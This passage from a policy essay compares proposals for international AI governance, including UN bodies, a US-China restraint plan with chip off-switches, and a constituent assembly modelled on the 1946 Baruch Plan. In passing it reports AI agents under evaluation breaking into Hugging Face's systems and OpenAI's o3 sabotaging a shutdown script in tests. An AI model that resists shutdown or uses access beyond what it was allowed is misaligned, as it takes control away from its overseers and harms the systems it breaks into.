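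The best reply to the network argument is that these forums agreed quickly because they required little. The code of conduct is voluntary, and none of the forums that produced it can stop a company from training a model. Having many routes helps an email arrive because any one of them is enough. But a limit on dangerous AI has to hold everywhere, so a developer that dislikes one forum's rules should not be able to choose another's.

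Many countries also have no part in the network. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide, yet 118 countries are outside the existing international ones. The network may be splitting too. China signed the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit but not the one from the next summit, in Seoul, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Kerry and colleagues belong to a forum on AI cooperation that titled its July 2026 briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026). They had already accepted that limits on military AI depend on the United States and China agreeing, and extra forums do not make that any easier.

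### What the UN added in 2026

Two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and an annual conference, began work in 2026. Neither can give orders to a government or a company. The resolution that created them, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), passed without a vote.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and may add briefs on particular subjects. It covers only non-military AI, so it cannot examine the uses that rival governments probably fear most. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, co-chair it.

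The UN chose a panel whose findings need nobody's approval, so states have no say over what it concludes. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a council of 40 states that would approve each annual report and could amend it by a two-thirds majority. Without that step, the scientists can publish quickly and bluntly, but their findings are easier to ignore because no government has endorsed them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that such bodies wither if they lose the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

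The United States objected to the panel even though the panel has no authority over AI. According to the Inquirer, the US representative said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if authoritarian regimes might influence them. An agency with such authority would probably face much stronger opposition.

The panel took three months to write its preliminary report, which came out on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the central problem as governments needing evidence to make good rules when conclusive evidence may come too late to prevent harm. The panel also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold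 between annual reports.

The shorter briefs partly make up for this. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the first one, from 21 September. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The brief was quick and useful, but the panel could not require OpenAI to change anything.

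The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand (UN, 2026). The programme covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to it, safety and human rights. The Dialogue lasts two days a year, involves no negotiation, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij). The first meeting ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). The next is due in May 2027.

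Camelli and de Mooij want governments to use the first two Dialogues to prepare a single framework, with annexes on subjects such as testing frontier models. They argue that states made progress on climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness only when they brought scattered initiatives together in this way. This contradicts the network view. The climate example supports both sides, however, because the 2015 Paris Agreement is a single text that lets each state set its own emissions target.

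### Plan A: open research and a rival's off-switch

Supporters of mutual restraint want binding limits on AI, but would have the great powers enforce them on each other. The fullest version of this proposal is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, an American group whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast that the AI race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* presents its recommended course, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

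The deal starts with each government declaring where its AI chips are and letting the other inspect the sites. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, estimates that large data centres hold about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress, so inspectors can ignore laptops and small companies. He explained this reasoning in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

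The parties then ban intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously. To show that they are complying, companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, along with live logs from their research data centres. They keep conversations with customers private, and they do not release the trained models, because terrorists could strip out their safeguards.

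Kokotajlo prefers public logs to an official inspectorate. A company might hide dangerous work from auditors by waiting until they had left or by passing it off as harmless safety research. Public logs would let scientists, rival companies and foreign governments look for such work too, and competitors would have a strong incentive to report it.

Openness would also let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This is Plan A's biggest departure from the Baruch Plan, which would have given the Atomic Development Authority a monopoly on dangerous work. Kokotajlo thinks a monopoly on advanced AI would be terrible because it would put an army of "supergeniuses" under a few people's command. He is thinking of company bosses and presidents, but the objection applies equally to the director of an international laboratory.

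*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research group Forethought, concludes with great uncertainty that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Another Forethought paper, *An international project to develop AGI*, however, tentatively favours a joint project of democracies, including the United States, over development by private companies, the American government or a UN-led project.

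The last part of Plan A guards against the deal's collapse. Companies would keep building data centres while the deal lasted, so any new race would begin with far more computing power than the old one. In Kokotajlo's example, developers who are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal broke down in 2033.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. One method is to design chips that stop working without a regular code from the rival government. The other is to build the data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia, say, and Chinese ones in Canada. In a crisis the rival could send in troops, and the owners would probably wreck their own chips before the troops arrived, so neither side would have to fire missiles at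 the other's territory.

Governments would settle most disputes long before anyone destroyed computing power. Suppose a Chinese company tried a new method that let AI learn much faster but broke existing safety techniques. This would show up in the logs, and the Chinese regulator could order the company to stop. If the regulator refused, the United States could protest or impose tariffs. It would destroy computing power only if it feared the experiment more than the loss of its own data centres. Other countries with AI programmes or chip industries would join the deal within a year or two, forming what the plan calls the Consortium, but each government would still regulate its own companies.

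Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, doubts that any country would carry out the threat to destroy the data centres. A country that launches nuclear weapons can expect retaliation, but a country that broke this deal might bet that its rival would protect its own economy rather than punish the breach. Plan A forecasts that by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans will have jobs, and the proceeds of AI will pay for a dividend to every citizen. Destroying the data centres would then destroy much of the population's income, so the threat would become less believable as AI became more powerful.

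Kokotajlo accepts that a government might call the others' bluff, but replies that the others would let it go ahead only if they thought the danger fairly small, and that the world would still have gained several years to prepare. Davidson proposes instead to stop building data centres but let algorithms improve, so that if the agreement collapsed there would be no stockpile of computing power to race with. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

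Openness also carries a risk, since a secret project could read everything the open ones published. Kokotajlo expects such a project to have too few chips to keep up, and says the open projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead of it. But if they had to speed up, the deal would provide less time than intended. Others worry about surveillance. In the discussion of *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan answered that it would still work if developers could release their models and if companies left far more of their customers' conversations unrecorded.

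A supporter of a central agency could reply that Plan A has too few penalties between a tariff and ruinous measures. An agency with its own powers could close one laboratory and leave everyone else's computers running. It would also give smaller countries a vote, whereas Plan A leaves the details of their influence to later negotiation. But Kokotajlo's greatest worry, that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, applies to an international regulator too.

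The plan estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like it will happen, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He has also changed his mind about the first step, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it, partly because Chinese developers copy so much from American developers that slowing the Americans would slow both.

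### An international body that states can switch off

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" comes closer to the Baruch Plan, because an international body would hold most of the computing power for advanced AI. The proposal extends an idea from Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who expect states to deter each other from seeking AI supremacy by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that counting a rival's chips and data centres probably does not reveal how close the rival is to supremacy, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

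The multi-sovereign version tries to solve this by putting the computers where every member can watch them. The new organisation would track chips from the factory and gather most of those used for frontier AI at a few secure, remote sites. All AI research that used more than a certain amount of computation would take place there under its supervision, and the limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient. Members would use the resulting models for approved purposes. At first the organisation would have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s to run those two industries jointly. States would regain control of more computing power as they came to trust the system.

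If a member broke the rules, the organisation could deny it the newest models, then all advanced models, and finally general computing power. The harsher steps would need more votes.

States would also have ways to stop the organisation. A large enough minority could vote to pause AI development over the organisation's objections, and a minority of perhaps 30 per cent could trigger remote off-switches in the chips. In an extreme case, a state with suitable missiles could destroy a site on its own, and the sites would be far from cities to limit deaths. Under multi-sovereign deterrence, members could still turn off the chips if someone captured the organisation and ignored its charter, whereas a Baruch-style agency is restrained mainly by its charter.

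States could also use an off-switch as a weapon. In an organisation of 50 states, 15 could shut down computers that the rest relied on, and could threaten to do so over trade or a border war. Requiring more states to agree would make this blackmail harder, but would also make it easier for a large bloc to protect a dangerous project. Only a few military powers could use the missile option, and they would be attacking property that belonged to everyone. Other governments might not believe that safety was the motive.

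Concentrating the chips would also make them easier to seize. The American consultants of 1946 planned to spread their plants among nations because of this danger. If a few sites held most of the world's advanced chips, the host countries would have much to gain by seizing them. The off-switches reduce the temptation if the host cannot disable them first.

### National advantage

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) would reject all of these arrangements. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that an agreement restrains only the countries that obey their own laws. American courts and agencies would enforce an AI treaty at home, they say, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They add that China is behind in leading models and advanced chips,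 so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else down.

As evidence, they cite Germany, which broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars while the other parties knew and did nothing. They also call the Soviet Union's record of keeping arms control treaties extremely poor. On AI, they cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding agent for 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Three and a half months before that disclosure, China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

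Dodge and Hochberg consider AI unsuitable for arms control. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see whether a model is writing a legal brief, planning a phishing campaign or helping to design a protein, and the same model can do all three in a day. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the paper that makes this point.) They also fear that an international agency would spread the technology it was supposed to control. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme gave states nuclear technology and training that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India's first nuclear explosive, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. This risk is a strong objection to Guerreschi's Lab, which would attract members by offering them a share in leading AI.

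They instead want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, chip-making machines, cloud services, software and skilled people, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. In their words, "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one".

The objection about verification is weaker against a Baruch-style agency than against an ordinary treaty. The agency would own the largest data centres, as the 1946 Authority would have owned the plutonium reactors, so it would not have to guess their purpose from outside. But this would mean taking over a large part of the modern economy, a much bigger demand than taking over an atomic industry that barely existed.

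Ordinary agreements may be easier to check than Dodge and Hochberg suppose. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that with a serious effort, governments could check rules on AI in data centres within a few years, though some other activities would be much harder to check. Denying China chips also requires knowing where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg concede that this is not going well. Singapore has charged three men over servers that allegedly went somewhere other than their declared destination, and at least eleven Chinese entities have sought restricted chips through cloud services. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling also hurts a future agreement, because China could not account for chips its government had lost track of.

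The Versailles example shows a failure to punish violations that everyone already knew about. Baruch drew much the same lesson and asked for penalties that no member could veto. It is doubtful that this would have worked, because other states would still have had to choose to act against a great power.

Being ahead of China does not protect a country from its own AI, and this is the greatest gap in the case for national advantage. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also came from an American company. A lead could help if the country used it to slow down and make its systems safer, but Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as it can.

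By some estimates, Western control over the key inputs to AI will last another five to ten years with good policy. After that, China would have its own supply, and the United States would have much less to offer in exchange for restraint. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted three more years after Baruch made his offer.

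## Why the 1946 plan failed and how an AI agency might be founded

*An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* (Guerreschi, 2024) argues that the world nearly created a powerful atomic authority in 1946, "but the UN Security Council veto impeded it". Guerreschi therefore wants to found the AI organisation through a constituent assembly, a meeting of delegates with a mandate to draft its charter, in which no state would have a veto. The process would aim to win the great powers' approval but could start without it.

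### Two different vetoes

The permanent members of the Security Council could veto the plan itself, and Guerreschi blames this veto for the plan's failure. If the plan had taken effect, they could also have vetoed the punishment of a violator, which is the power Baruch wanted to abolish.

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on punishment, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) consider a mistake in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They call the veto over punishment strategically irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse anyway, and the only serious sanction left would be the threat of war, which other states could make without a vote. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said much the same in September 1946. But Baruch had little room to compromise on the veto because he had told the American public so often that it mattered.

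The Soviet Union vetoed approval of the plan in June 1948, but no voting rule could have bound it to a treaty it refused to join. Two bodies that had no veto did back the plan. The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its main points in December 1946, and the General Assembly endorsed the majority's version in November 1948. The Soviet Union continued to build its bomb regardless. The ten states that voted for the plan in 1946 could have signed a treaty among themselves, but an Atomic Development Authority with no access to Soviet mines and laboratories would have been of little use to them.

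### What Stalin wanted

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin's determination to have a bomb was probably the most important cause. He began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from late 1946. That October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, had warned Molotov that the Soviet "passive defense" made the country appear to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were making the same criticism, and proposed adding permanent international control, with its own inspection bodies, to the Soviet position. Stalin approved two days later. The care they took over their position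 does not show that they wanted an agreement, because a reasoned alternative also made it easier to criticise the Baruch Plan and to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government was not interested in the American proposals and wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Lindsay concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. This is one American's account of a single conversation, but it fits the Soviet government's actions at the time.

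Stalin also had a military reason to refuse inspectors. They would have learned where his atomic plants were, and the American air force could then have bombed them. Several American generals and writers openly favoured a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

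### The dispute over stages

Both governments accepted that the change to international control would take time, but they disagreed about who should give something up first. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by American consultants, had said that the order of the steps might decide whether other nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. It insisted only that control of raw materials come first, and left most of the timetable to negotiation. It also assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

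Under Baruch's version of the plan, an early step would have been a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States continued to make bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned where the ore was and then abandoned the plan, having given up very little. Wallace compared the Soviet Union to a card player with only two cards, its uranium deposits and the progress of its research, and said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

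The sequence the Soviets proposed had the opposite fault. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, summarises it as a ban on the bomb before any meaningful negotiation about control. The United States would have destroyed its weapons before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

A compromise might have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete, as in a plan the State Department had drawn up in December 1945. Once Baruch took over, American officials argued among themselves about the veto but never considered changing the stages, according to the Department of Energy. More flexible bargaining would have been worth trying, but Sobolev's remarks to Lindsay suggest it would not have been enough.

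### American doubts, secrecy and spies

The American government was not firmly committed to its own plan. In July 1946, a month after Baruch's speech, Truman wrote to him that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. That same month the American military exploded two atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team thought they had already offered as much as the United States safely could. They preferred no deal to a worse one, since they expected American dominance in atomic weapons to last for decades.

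The American army was also shrinking fast. Leneice Wu's 1972 study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan*, describes the United States as relying on its possession of the bomb instead of large numbers of troops. Officials who thought the bomb was holding back the Soviet army in Europe were unlikely to give it up in return for a promise.

Secrecy made American officials overconfident. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and was many years from a weapon. Several leading scientists disagreed, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case, and Truman accepted Groves's view. American officers knew little even about their own arsenal. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was shocked when Lilienthal told him the size of the arsenal in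 1947. Because the government overestimated both its lead and its arsenal, it had less reason to bargain.

Soviet spying also damaged the plan's prospects. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet agents had been stealing atomic information in Canada and the United States. Public support for international control fell, and even some scientists became more cautious. Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians disagree about how much the espionage changed American policy. It did make it harder to argue for sharing information with the Soviet Union, which several stages of the plan required.

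### What another voting rule could have changed

Majority voting would have removed one of these obstacles, the Soviet veto in the Security Council. It could not have made Stalin give up his bomb, corrected Truman's overestimate of the American lead, or made inspections safe for the inspected country.

An assembly without a veto might even have made the Soviet Union more hostile. In December 1945 the Soviet government had insisted that the new commission report to the Security Council on security matters, because most members of the General Assembly were closer to Washington. Skobeltsyn expected that any international control body would probably be American in practice. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted and relied on the veto for protection, so an assembly without one would have confirmed its fears. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto, although Guerreschi has described Gromyko's plan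 as free of it.

A larger drafting body might have written a fairer timetable for the stages than either the Americans or the Soviets proposed, because countries without bombs had reasons to want both early inspections and an early limit on American production. The two powers could still have rejected it. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and more accommodating successors, or rough military equality between the two powers. They also warn against inferring too much from a single case.

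*Cold War to Code War*, by another AI campaign, ControlAI, draws a different lesson from the 1946 plan's failure: countries strongly resist giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would be good for humanity. This explanation fits the evidence better than blaming the veto, which was only one way a state could protect its sovereignty.

### How the constituent assembly would work

Guerreschi's model is the founding of the United States. Five American states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention, which wrote the Constitution in Philadelphia the following year. Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention...*, propose to repeat these steps for the whole world:

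1. A small and diverse group of states, perhaps only seven, would meet to design the process.
2. They would recruit dozens more and agree on the assembly's mandate and the rules for electing it.
3. The assembly would draft a charter, deciding by majority instead of unanimity.
4. The charter would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it.

In spring 2024, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative added that citizens would directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates under the same rules everywhere, and that a random draw would choose another 5 per cent. It did not explain who would choose the remaining 75 per cent, though governments presumably would. Uniform elections would be a problem for China, where the Communist Party has never allowed a competitive national election. The assembly could exempt China, but then the rules would no longer be the same everywhere.

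Votes would depend mainly on each country's population and GDP. The Initiative justifies this on the grounds that more than three billion people are illiterate or have no internet access. The assembly's mandate would commit states to connecting and educating nearly everyone by a set date, and the influence of GDP would gradually fall to zero. Illiteracy and lack of internet access are odd reasons to count GDP, which measures a country's wealth and not how many of its people can read. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) gave a more convincing reason, "geopolitical realism", since powerful countries will not join a body in which they have little influence.

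The United States and China could apply at any time, but whichever applied first would have its membership suspended until the other joined. This would stop one superpower from taking over the organisation while its rival was absent. But it would also give the two most important countries a veto over each other's membership, even though the plan is designed to avoid vetoes. The neutrality rule for the secure-device certifier has the same flaw.

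### One way of weighting the votes

The campaign has published no formula, so the calculation below is only an illustration. It treats five countries as the whole assembly. Each country's voting weight is the average of its share of their combined population and its share of their combined GDP. The inputs are rounded estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Country | Population (millions) | GDP (trillions of dollars) | Share of population | Share of GDP | Voting weight |
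|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 1,416 | 19.4 | 38.5% | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| United States | 347 | 30.6 | 9.4% | 54.0% | 31.7% |
| India | 1,464 | 4.1 | 39.8% | 7.2% | 23.5% |
| Brazil | 213 | 2.3 | 5.8% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Nigeria | 238 | 0.3 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

Any two of China, the United States and India would have a majority, so Brazil and Nigeria, with some 450 million people between them, could never change the result of a simple majority vote. They would have more possible allies in a larger assembly, but a small country would still have good reason to question how much its vote could affect the result.

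Once GDP no longer counted, each country's voting weight would equal its share of the population. The American share of the vote would drop from 31.7 to 9.4 per cent, while India's would rise to 39.8 per cent. The United States would be agreeing in advance to lose most of its influence, on a timetable it could not reverse by itself. The problem of stages would return, but now the United States would be the country that lost more at each step.

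The choice of statistics would also affect each country's share of the votes. If the assembly adjusted GDP for differences in prices between countries, the United States would start with only about a fifth of the votes. And if the United States and China were absent, India would have 69 per cent of the votes among the remaining three and could decide everything alone. A small founding group with one very large member would need a cap on voting weights or a different formula.

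### Whether thirteen former colonies are a fair comparison

The American example is relevant because the states escaped a veto. Under the Articles of Confederation, their first constitution, any amendment needed the approval of every state legislature. Rhode Island used this rule in 1782 to block a national import duty that the other states largely supported. The delegates at Philadelphia required only nine of the thirteen states to ratify their new constitution. The campaign's 65 per cent threshold would also have required nine, since 65 per cent of thirteen is 8.45.

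But those nine ratifications bound only the states that had ratified. North Carolina stayed out until November 1789. Rhode Island joined in May 1790 by a margin of two votes, shortly after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. The other states could put that kind of pressure on a neighbour of about 70,000 people, but fifty small and medium-sized countries could not do the same to the United States or China.

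Virginia, the most populous state, called the Annapolis meeting, whereas the AI assembly would probably begin without China or the United States, the two countries that matter most. The thirteen states also already shared a Congress and had recently fought a war on the same side. China and the United States share no institution with comparable authority, and each regards the other as its main rival.

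The bargaining in Philadelphia was harder than the campaign suggests. It took nearly four months, not two, and the delegates met in secret. The small states refused to let population determine all the votes, and obtained a Senate in which every state had equal representation. The campaign's plan offers no similar protection to Brazil or Nigeria. Southern delegates obtained protection for the slave trade until 1808, which harmed people who had no say in the matter. Who takes part in an assembly matters because its members can reach agreement by harming people outside it.

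Guerreschi also cites the founding of the Swiss federation. Switzerland adopted its federal constitution in 1848, less than a year after the majority of cantons defeated a league of Catholic cantons in a civil war, so its founding is a poor model for an AI agency.

The International Criminal Court is a more recent example of an institution founded without the superpowers. A conference in Rome adopted its statute in 1998 by 120 votes to seven, with the United States and China among those opposed. The statute took effect in 2002 after 60 ratifications. The court can prosecute crimes committed on its members' territory even though several great powers never joined. A ban on dangerous AI would be less useful without the great powers, because if an American or Chinese company lost control of a superintelligence, the countries that had signed the ban would be in danger too.

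### The campaign's turn to Washington and Beijing

At the start of 2025, Guerreschi still opposed leaving the treaty to the United States and China. He repeated his argument that other states would not obey bans they had not helped write, and added that outsiders could not judge the talks until the two governments published a text.

By the end of that year the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI had made what it called a "major strategic pivot", from working with many states to persuading individuals with influence over Trump. Guerreschi explained that even a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would achieve nothing unless the United States and China signed it, that neither Trump nor Xi Jinping was likely to accept a treaty led by others, and that little time was left before superintelligence. Xi had repeatedly called for global governance of AI, so Guerreschi concluded that Trump was the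 one to persuade. The campaign does not give its failure to recruit any states as a reason, but that failure must have made the old approach harder to defend.

The campaign wanted to reach Vice President JD Vance, Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Pope Leo XIV, among others. It studied each one's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and wrote letters to suit them. It hoped that three or four of them would go to Trump together before he met Xi in spring 2026. They would present the treaty as "peace through strength" and as his signature achievement. They could also tell him that Baruch had presented his plan on the day Trump was born. No joint approach is known to have taken place, and in May the campaign published an open letter to Trump instead.

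The new strategy corrects the main weakness of the old one, which could have produced a charter without the two countries it most needed to bind. It also has some support from Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that realists, meaning people who care mainly about their own country's power, may be essential to making international control official policy. But they also found that the realists of 1946 were weakly committed and gave up quickly when circumstances changed. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. A president who backed a treaty for his legacy might drop it just as easily.

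The campaign also has not answered the objection Guerreschi himself raised in January 2025. In early 2026 he still promised a better way to make treaties than the one that failed in 1946. But if two presidents settle the main terms between themselves, an assembly of other countries will have much less to decide.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a weaker result, in which the two sides would continue an AI dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments". Xi called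 for AI to remain under human control, while Trump said he would leave American regulation as it was.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also talked about superintelligence without defining it. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

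A channel for reporting incidents would be useful because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it would require very little of either government. The military promise resembles Gromyko's ban of 1946 in that nobody checks whether either side keeps it. Checking would be very difficult anyway, because a satellite that can photograph a missile silo cannot show whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation before approving it.

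Neither meeting produced a limit on how capable AI may become, or an institution to enforce one. Governments moved faster after Hiroshima, when they set up a UN commission ten weeks after a joint declaration. Superintelligence is now a subject for the two presidents, as the campaign had hoped, but no public evidence shows that the campaign brought this about.

The United States also tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. As in 1946, the American government was discussing restraint while protecting its lead. If it insists on keeping that lead until a control system is working, the Chinese government can make the same complaint Pravda made about the bomb.

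### Where AI differs from atomic energy

Much of the research on AI governance draws on nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and argued that nuclear comparisons can be useful even where the two technologies differ. They provide concepts such as deterrence, help researchers avoid methods that failed, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan helps Guerreschi mostly by making a bold proposal easier to discuss, since it shows that a government with a monopoly on a dangerous technology once offered to share control of it.

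Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If they are right, an AI treaty may become easier to agree on as China catches up with the United States. It may also become easier if both governments start to fear their own AI systems more than each other's.

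Several of the differences Hatz lists would make an AI agency harder to found. AI has uses throughout the economy, and private companies lead its development. Truman's government owned the plants it was offering to hand over, but an American president today would first have to compel or buy out some of the world's most valuable companies. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the destruction of Hiroshima had left no doubt about the danger of the bomb.

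Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons in military value. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs bring it little further advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being worth having, so the leading country may always have a reason to keep developing it. However, they thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than the governments of 1946 had, and had fewer directly opposed interests. The dispute over chips has since made the claim about interests less reassuring.

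AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium because they come from a small number of suppliers. Baker believes that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear arms agreements, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. But Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Once a developer releases a trained model, other people can copy it without owning the chips that trained it. Controlling chips will therefore achieve less as more powerful models become public, and if the agency takes many years to found, it could have much less to control.

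## Whether the body that builds AI should also police it

Whoever drafts an AI agency's charter will have to decide whether the organisation that builds advanced AI should also enforce the limits on it. The American consultants of 1946 proposed giving both jobs to one body. Guerreschi similarly places the Lab and the AI Safety Agency in a single organisation. Since 1946, governments have combined the two jobs in several industries and have often separated them after an accident.

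### The 1946 case for combining them

Barnard and colleagues first looked for a way to make inspection work on its own. They gave up partly because it would require large numbers of highly qualified experts to spend their careers auditing accounts and looking for evidence of bad faith, and they doubted that good scientists would want to. They expected such an agency to attract the kind of men who had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Airlines were attracting able young people because the industry was growing, and an agency that also developed atomic power might attract them too. The five consultants had no data on this, but all of them had managed large organisations.

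The consultants also thought that inspectors would fall behind the science. An inspector cannot look for a process he has never heard of, and a government that wanted to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating possible. The uranium-separation plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous power, so a copy would be hard to hide. The consultants expected this to remain true, but pointed out that it was "not a law of nature". If someone found a way to build a small plant, the people responsible for preventing atomic war needed to know first.

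The remaining argument was that if governments ran their own plants under inspection, any that suspected a neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too. The inspectors would make this worse by publicly questioning a nation's good faith. They might have to track where its scientists worked, and probably its students as well. The consultants expected international ownership of the dangerous plants to remove this rivalry.

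The consultants accepted that their Authority would have "a dual purpose", promoting atomic energy while keeping the world safe from it. They believed that a careful charter could make the two aims compatible. They worried more that the Authority would grow too large, and hoped that competition from outside scientists would correct any "bureaucratic inbreeding". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also suggests that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

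### The US Atomic Energy Commission

People who want to separate building AI from policing it argue that a body that depends on a technology's success will judge its dangers leniently. This can happen without corruption, because an official who has spent ten years on a reactor programme probably believes in it and will find reasons to doubt a test that threatens it.

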